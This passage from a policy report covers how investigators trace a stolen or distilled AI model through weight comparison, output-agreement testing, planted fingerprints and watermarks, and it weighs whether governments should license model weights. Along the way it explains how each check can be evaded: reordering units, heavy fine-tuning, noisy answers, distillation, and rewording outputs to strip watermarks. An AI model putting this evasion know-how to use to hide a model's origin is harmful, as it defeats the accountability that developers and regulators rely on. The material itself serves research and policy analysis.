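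During the review of its 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-written text.

The agencies' strongest point is that these companies built systems to switch accounts automatically when one was blocked, which companies don't usually do for something they hardly need. Distillation probably saved them time and computing power, but the public evidence can't show how much. They still needed chips to train and run the student model.

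The agencies recommend that American companies watch for unusual accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would be less useful for training another model, but they would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake, who might never find out.

### Testing where a model came from

An investigator who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately are unlikely to match number for number, while a lightly fine-tuned copy stays close to its parent. A thief can reorder the units inside each layer, which moves the numbers without changing the model's answers, so investigators also look for patterns that survive reordering.

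In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI compared the spread of weight values in each layer of a Huawei model and Alibaba's Qwen. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built its model on Qwen's weights. Huawei's laboratory denied this and said it had trained the model itself. A high correlation suggests copying, but models with similar designs and training recipes may develop similar patterns independently.

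When a stolen model runs on someone else's server, an investigator may be able to see only its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) present a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They send the suspect model and a possible parent the same short random prompts, chosen so that the next token isn't obvious, and count how often both models pick the same token. They then compare the suspect with unrelated control models in the same way. The test reports descent only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

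For example, suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the possible parent 450 times and with the closest control 380 times. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand tries. If the suspect agreed with the parent only 400 times, chance would be a reasonable explanation and there would be no finding to report.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two sets of popular open models, one with 100 derived models and the other with 383. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the test's reports of descent were correct, and it detected 80–90% of the derived models. But with only four controls picked at random from the more varied set, fewer than 10% of its reports were correct.

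These results may not carry over to a stolen frontier model. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than the leading ones, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test. Heavy fine-tuning or deliberate noise in the answers would weaken the test. It would also produce many false positives if stolen models were rare. If an office tested 1,000 models, ten of them stolen, and the test caught 85% of the stolen ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag about 58 models, of which only eight or nine would be stolen. The test is better for checking a suspicion than for searching a whole market. When the investigator names one possible parent in advance, nearly all the test's positive results are correct.

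A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. If a rival's service later gives the same reply, that is strong evidence of copying. In 2025 Anshul Nasery and colleagues reported planting 24,576 such pairs in a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it less useful, and the pairs survived ordinary fine-tuning. The large number helps because a thief who sees one pair can train it away. A developer could also give each licensed copy its own set, and so trace a leaked file to whoever leaked it. Nikolić and colleagues object that fingerprints require changes to the model's training and often hold up poorly under later customisation.

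Distillation defeats most of this, as the table shows. The entries for distillation are mostly inferences from how each test works.

| Test | What the investigator needs | After light fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare weights | Both files | Close match | No match |
| Compare answers | Access to the suspect, the possible parent and good controls | Usually detects the parent | May show a resemblance, without showing whether the weights were copied |
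| Planted fingerprint | The secret prompts and access to the suspect | Usually survives | Usually lost, since the student never sees the secret prompt |

Watermarked text is an exception. Some developers can bias a model's choice of words in a pattern that readers don't notice, and a student model trained on that text picks up a trace of the pattern. Meta researchers reported in 2024 that they could detect the trace with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. A distiller who has another model reword the answers would probably remove much of the watermark.

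### Should governments license weights at all?

Many critics think governments should not restrict model weights, and most of them are defending open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models spreads defensive tools widely, and that governments should drop export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. An article in Just Security points out that a licence requirement would force developers to check everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. Another Just Security article warns that universities, start-ups and most governments can't train large models themselves and would build on Chinese ones if American open models disappeared.

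Export licensing of weights also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. In a similar case in 1999, a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers read code to learn ideas from it and almost nobody reads weights.

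Those who want some control, such as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) in *Beyond the Binary*, reply that nobody can recall a released model and that users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a duty would have to apply before release, and so would an export licence, which would achieve nothing once anyone can download the file.

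The case against licensing closed weights is weaker. The January 2025 rule exempted open models, so it would not have affected researchers who use them. It would mainly have burdened companies with customers or staff abroad. The June 2026 order showed how heavy that burden can be when a rule is too broad, as two leading models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks. A narrower licence could require the holder to limit how fast data leaves the building, log who opens the file and plant a separate fingerprint in each copy. These conditions would make a leak less likely and easier to trace, although no licence could limit how many copies were made after a leak.

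Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models, while Washington seemed certain to add more Chinese companies to the Entity List. Chinese restrictions would affect only future releases, because developers around the world already have copies of the Qwen and Kimi models and could keep using them or naming them as the source of derived models.
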